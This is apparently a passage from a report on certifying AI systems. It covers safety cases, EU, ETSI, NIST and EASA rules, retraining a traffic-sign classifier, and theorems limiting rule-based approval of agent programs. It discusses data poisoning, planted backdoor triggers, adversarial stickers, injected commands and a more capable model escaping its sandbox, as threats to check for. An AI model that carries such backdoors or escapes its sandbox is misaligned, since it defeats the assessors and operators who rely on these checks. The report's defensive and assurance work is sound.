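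*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether developers of the most capable models comply with future regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star", and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections that developers could cite in a safety case, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release.

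The main objection is that developers write the argument themselves and usually want it to succeed. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe given its long record.

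Independent assessors can reduce this risk if they have enough access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot looks much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

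An assurance case is probably still the best format for certifying a learned component, because no single kind of evidence covers all the attacks. Its value depends on the assessor's power to look for missing evidence and reject the argument.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The article doesn't set a test or pass mark.

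These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the technical detail, including a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. A developer who follows a standard that the EU has formally listed gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume compliance unless they find evidence against it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the drafts were late and there was no such presumption. The paper used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess a system that recognises emotions in faces, and concluded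 that the result did not count as the legal assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't count either. For most of the listed uses, developers do the legal assessment without an outside assessor.

Article 15 does not directly cover either of this report's examples. Cars have separate approval rules, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list of high-risk uses.

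The most specific text is the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the standards organisation ETSI adopted in December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards.

In the United States, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI in August 2025. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The proposal included overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

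The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, and in November 2025 it proposed more detailed rules. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have worked on a matching development standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for models that stop learning before they enter service.

| Rule | Attacks it names | Proof it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoning of data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |
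| ETSI EN 304 223 | Poisoning, indirect prompt injection, model inversion, membership inference | An audit trail, hashes of released model components, security tests before release |
| NIST overlays | Depends on the kind of system | Documents, interviews and tests, as for NIST's other controls |
| EASA guidance | Asks applicants to identify threats specific to machine learning | Evidence on the operating conditions, the data, the training and the final model |

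(Model inversion and membership inference are ways of learning about the training data from a model's answers.)

ETSI distinguishes what developers "shall" do from what they "should" do. They shall test every model for security before release, and should use independent testers. They shall publish hashes of the model components they supply. They shall also record where training data from public sources came from, and should include the web address and date. These details help if someone later reports that an attacker controlled a site during a certain month. But ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all".

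ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The requirement sets no limit on the attacker, so no one could prove that a system such as a coding agent meets it. ETSI also recognises that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies, so an assessor has to decide how much resistance is enough.

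### The sign classifier before and after retraining

Suppose an assessor has approved the carmaker's sign classifier, and the carmaker then adds 50,000 winter photographs to the original million and retrains it. The network design and the chip stay the same. The table shows how retraining affects each part of the evidence.

| Evidence | Valid after retraining? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the company's procedures | Yes | Nothing, unless the procedures or contractors changed |
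| Source records and label checks | For the old photographs | Checks on the 50,000 new ones |
| Poison filters | No | The filters, on all 1,050,000 photographs |
| Accuracy for each kind of sign | No | Tests on all 43 kinds, including signs in snow |
| Search for backdoor triggers | No | All 43 searches |
| Robustness proofs | No | The proofs, with the new weights as the chip rounds them |
| Tests with stickers on real signs | No | Tests with stickers designed for the new weights |
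| Signature check on the chip | Yes, but not for the old hash | A new signature, and a test that the chip rejects altered files |
| Limits on how the car reacts to one reading | Yes | A check that the connection to the classifier is unchanged |

The filters have to run on the old photographs again because the new model produces different activations and because poisoned data can accumulate. An attacker who planted 150 false labels last year and another 150 this year may only now have enough for a backdoor.

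Label checks can focus on the new photographs. If 250 of the 50,000 new labels are false, a second person who relabels 600 of the new photographs has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the 600 come from the whole collection instead, the chance is 13%.

The carmaker can also run both versions on the same 20,000 test photographs and look at every changed answer. If 0.3% of the answers changed, one person can inspect those 60 photographs in an afternoon. This is a good way to find accidental damage, but not a good way to find a backdoor.

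If the full reassessment takes six weeks and the carmaker retrains every month, the certificate will always describe an old version. The carmaker could release updates less often, but an urgent security repair can't wait. In that case, the carmaker can return to the last approved version. The evidence for that version is still valid, except where the new attack has disproved it.

The AI Act offers another option for systems that keep learning after release. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new assessment, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer described it in advance and the first assessment covered it. US regulators accept similar plans for changes to medical devices. A plan might allow updates using new winter photographs from approved sources as long as accuracy stays above a stated level for every kind of sign. A poisoned update could meet both conditions,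 so the plan would also need the security checks in the table.

ETSI is less strict about updates. It recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Developers must still repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

Evidence can also become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. If someone publishes a better method of designing stickers, the old sticker tests lose most of their value, but the robustness proofs and the audit are unaffected.

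### Whether fixed rules can approve an agent's programs

An assessor certifying a coding agent may need to judge which of the programs it writes and runs are safe. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no fixed set of rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones if a machine must be able to check the evidence for every approval.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and, if M stops, performs a forbidden action such as deleting the customer database. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. Rules that could approve every safe program could therefore be used to identify every program that runs forever, which Turing's result rules out.

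A similar program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the database if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so approving it would require a proof of the conjecture.

Unsafe programs are easier to identify than safe ones, because anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see the forbidden action. For some other rules, no procedure can confirm every program that follows the rule or every program that breaks it. One example is a rule that a program must keep a secret, if the observer can't tell a program that has stopped from one that is slow. Another is a rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

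No correct set of rules, however long, approves every safe program. Given any such set, Pérez-Acle constructs a program, only slightly longer than the rules, that searches for its own approval under them and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Correct rules can never approve this program, because it would then perform the forbidden action. It therefore never acts, so it is a safe program that the rules fail to approve. Unlike Vassilev's theorem about filters, this result requires the rules to approve every safe program, so blocking everything is not a counterexample.

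*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves a related limit for whole systems. No procedure can always finish and correctly predict whether any given system will stay within its rules forever. Adding outside checkers doesn't help if they are programs too, because one program could do the work of all of them.

These theorems still allow a lot of checking in practice. They don't apply to the sign classifier, which does a fixed number of calculations on each photograph and then stops. For an agent's programs, a time limit removes the obstacle in principle, since a checker can run each program in a sandbox until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this, because a program could run such a checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

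Checkers that stop early rarely miss unsafe behavior in ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that watched only the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none. The checkers that stopped early all failed every time against programs written to defeat them.

An assessor can also accept rules that reject some safe programs. Linux, for example, loads certain small programs into its core only if a verifier can prove them safe. Rejecting safe programs makes a system less useful. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny artificial programs, a rule that rejected any program containing a forbidden instruction accepted 72% of the safe programs with three states and 47% of those with five.

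A company can check each action just before the agent takes it, instead of judging the program in advance. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) works out which policies such a check can enforce when actions are irreversible. Any violation has to become visible at a definite moment that the check can recognise. The check can enforce "Never connect to an unapproved address", but not "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it would have to allow or block the payment before anyone knew whether the confirmation would come. A system that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives could enforce the second policy.

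Careful wording can make a requirement enforceable. A software company can't check in advance that its AI agent will eventually restore every file it deletes, but it can require a completed backup before each deletion. An assessor could then certify the mechanism that blocks deletions without a backup, whichever model the agent uses. An injected command could still delete a file that has a backup.

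### Keeping evidence valid through changes

Anisetti and colleagues concluded that certification has to continue throughout a model's life and guide how it changes. A certificate could list, for each claim, the hashes of the model and data and the attacks that testers tried. Software could then automatically withdraw a claim when something the claim depends on changes. An unsolved problem is how to tell which claims still hold after a change, so that the company doesn't have to repeat the whole certification.

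The size of the change is a poor guide. A Lazarus backdoor changes far fewer weights than harmless fine-tuning does.

The effect on the model's outputs is more useful. Suppose the carmaker has proved that, for every small change to a photograph, the score for "stop" beats every other label by at least m. If retraining changes each score by at most δ anywhere in that region, then the new lead is at least

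m − 2δ

because the score for "stop" can fall by δ while another rises by δ. With a lead of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the new lead is at least 0.3 and the old proof still holds. But finding a reliable δ means analysing both networks over the whole region, which can be as hard as a new proof, and retraining on 50,000 new photographs may well change the scores by more than the lead allows.

Companies can also rely more on protections outside the model. A sandbox that blocks unapproved connections keeps working after the model changes, provided the new model is no better at escaping it. Companies need to test this separately, because a more capable model may find a flaw in the sandbox that the old one couldn't.

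Researchers could test a shortened reassessment by retraining a classifier a few hundred times and secretly planting a backdoor, false labels or another defect in some of the updates. One team would repeat every check, and another only those the shortened procedure requires. The defects that only the first team found would show how much security the shortcut gives up, at least against those kinds of attack. The margin m has no equivalent for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so an assessor can't calculate how long a passed test will remain good evidence.
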